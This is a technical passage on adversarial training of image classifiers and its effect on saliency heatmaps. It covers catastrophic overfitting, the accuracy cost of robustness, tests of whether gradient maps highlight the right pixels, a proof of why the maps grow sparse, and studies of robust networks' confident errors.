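Because every step includes an attack, adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, according to an estimate that Wang and colleagues cite. They saved time by training first on small pictures with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-sized pictures with three-step attacks.

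When adversarial training uses attacks that need less compute, the network can suddenly lose its robustness to stronger attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a strong fast method collapsed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.5%. In the paper's comparison, only a method that needs several times as much compute did better.

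Robust networks also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared the 186 networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where the accuracy of an ordinary network of exactly the same design was known, the robust networks were less accurate by an average of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the data and the budget. The leading CIFAR-10 network seems to have nearly closed the gap, with 93.7% accuracy against 94.8% for the ordinary network in the table. But it is much larger and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images, which would probably have helped an ordinary network too.

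### Whether the heatmaps improve

Adversarially trained networks have class regions of lower dimension and apparently less superposition, so their errors might be easier to explain. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this for gradient maps. They kept only the $k$ percent of pixels with the largest gradients in every picture, trained a new network on these remnants, and measured its accuracy. They did the same with the $k$ percent that had the smallest gradients, and took the difference:

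$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

A random ranking of pixels scores zero on average. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels ranked most important in the heatmap predicted the label less well than those ranked least important. For adversarially trained networks, the score was positive and rose with the training budget.

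The score measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built pictures in which they knew which part mattered. Each had a handwritten 0 or 1 placed at random in the top or bottom half, and a meaningless square in the other half. Networks trained on these pictures were almost never wrong, and blacking out the square hardly ever changed their answers. Yet the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the square, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

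Shah and colleagues attribute this to "feature leakage", in which an ordinary network's map also highlights places where other pictures in the collection have their digit. When they always put the digit at the top, the ordinary networks' maps no longer highlighted the square. They also proved, for a simplified version of the task, that an ordinary network with one very wide hidden layer can have equally large gradients in every position where a digit might appear.

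They count the highlighted square as an error, which is right if the heatmap is supposed to show why the network gave its answer. But a large gradient there also means that small changes to the square would move the logit, and an attacker could use that. So the ordinary network's heatmap may accurately show where the network is vulnerable.

Adversarial training improves only some heatmap methods. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional networks, using nine heatmap methods. Adversarial training helped three gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, locate the main object, but made no significant difference to Grad-CAM or to methods that cover parts of the picture, such as LIME.

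In two other tests, ordinary networks did better on insertion and adversarially trained networks did better on deletion, whatever the heatmap method. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this to confidence. Adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's average confidence from 89% to 56% on images that both versions classified correctly. Both tests average the label's probability as pixels are added (insertion) or removed (deletion), so a less confident network tends to score lower on both. A lower score counts as worse on insertion but better on deletion, even if the heatmap is equally good.

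### Why the maps become sparse

The gradient maps of adversarially trained networks are also sparser, with most of the weight on a few pixels. A proof from October 2026 offers an explanation. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, start from the known result that, for some loss functions, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training plus a penalty on how much the output can change within the budget. For small changes under the max norm, the largest possible change is

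$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \nabla f(x)^\top \delta = \epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

This is the sum from the toy classifier, with gradients in place of weights. Penalizing a sum of absolute values tends to produce a few large entries and many zeros.

Suppose a linear classifier's logit must differ by 1 between two classes. The classifier could use one pixel that differs by 0.5 between the classes, with a weight of 2, or 1,000 pixels that each differ by 0.01, with weights of 0.1. The absolute weights add up to 2 in the first case and 100 in the second, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.01 can move the logit by 0.02 in the first case and by 1 in the second. Training with the penalty therefore favours the single pixel, which reduces the heatmap from 1,000 points to one.

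Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes. They let the amount of data and the number of neurons grow while the budget and a penalty on large weights shrink to zero at matching rates. In the limit, training picks from the classifiers with the lowest possible loss one that minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\, [f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

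The first term is the sum of absolute gradients, averaged over the data. The second measures how large the network's weights have to be, and $\alpha$ sets its importance. The theorem does not cover deeper networks, and it applies to a close variant of the usual adversarial training. Real training also uses a fixed budget.

Experiments on larger networks agree with the theory. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, higher training budgets produced smaller and sparser gradients. One measure of sparsity was the share of gradient values below a threshold, which would also rise if every value shrank. A second measure, which ignores overall size, showed the same trend, so the gradients had become sparser as well as smaller.

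### Sparse maps and correct maps

A sparser map is easier to read but not necessarily more correct. In the linear example, the map with 1,000 points and the map with one point are each exact for their own classifier. Adversarial training replaces the network, so the new network's map cannot show why the old network labelled the panda "gibbon".

A map can also be too sparse. Lunk and colleagues point out that their penalty pushes the gradient to zero for many images, leaving sparse but non-zero gradients mainly near the decision boundary. An image well inside a class region could then have a blank map, even though the network used the image to reach its answer. Integrated gradients was designed for such flat regions.

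Maps can also improve without becoming sparser. Lunk and colleagues found that adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length did not raise their size-independent measure of sparsity. Yet Shah and colleagues used the same kind of limit to train the networks whose maps singled out the digit in their pictures. The two teams used different data, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that something other than the penalty that makes maps sparse made Shah and colleagues' maps correct.

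### The errors that remain

People would not necessarily understand the confident errors of robust networks. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched for pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet networks confidently disagree. They adjusted the input to an image generator until one network gave a high probability to one class, such as "lion", and the other to a different class, such as "race car". They made 1,008 pictures from pairings of four networks, and ten people chose between the two labels for each picture.

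On the pictures made with a given network, that network predicted people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people predicted them about 86% of the time. The networks' figures look worse than they are, because they had to average 50% across the four networks. The two networks used for each picture disagree on it, so each human answer matches exactly one of them. The result still shows that no network was clearly closer to people than the others.

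A better comparison comes from 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The search had selected pictures on which robust networks disagree, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs. A debugger also has no original to compare these pictures with, unlike in the panda example, because they came from a generator.
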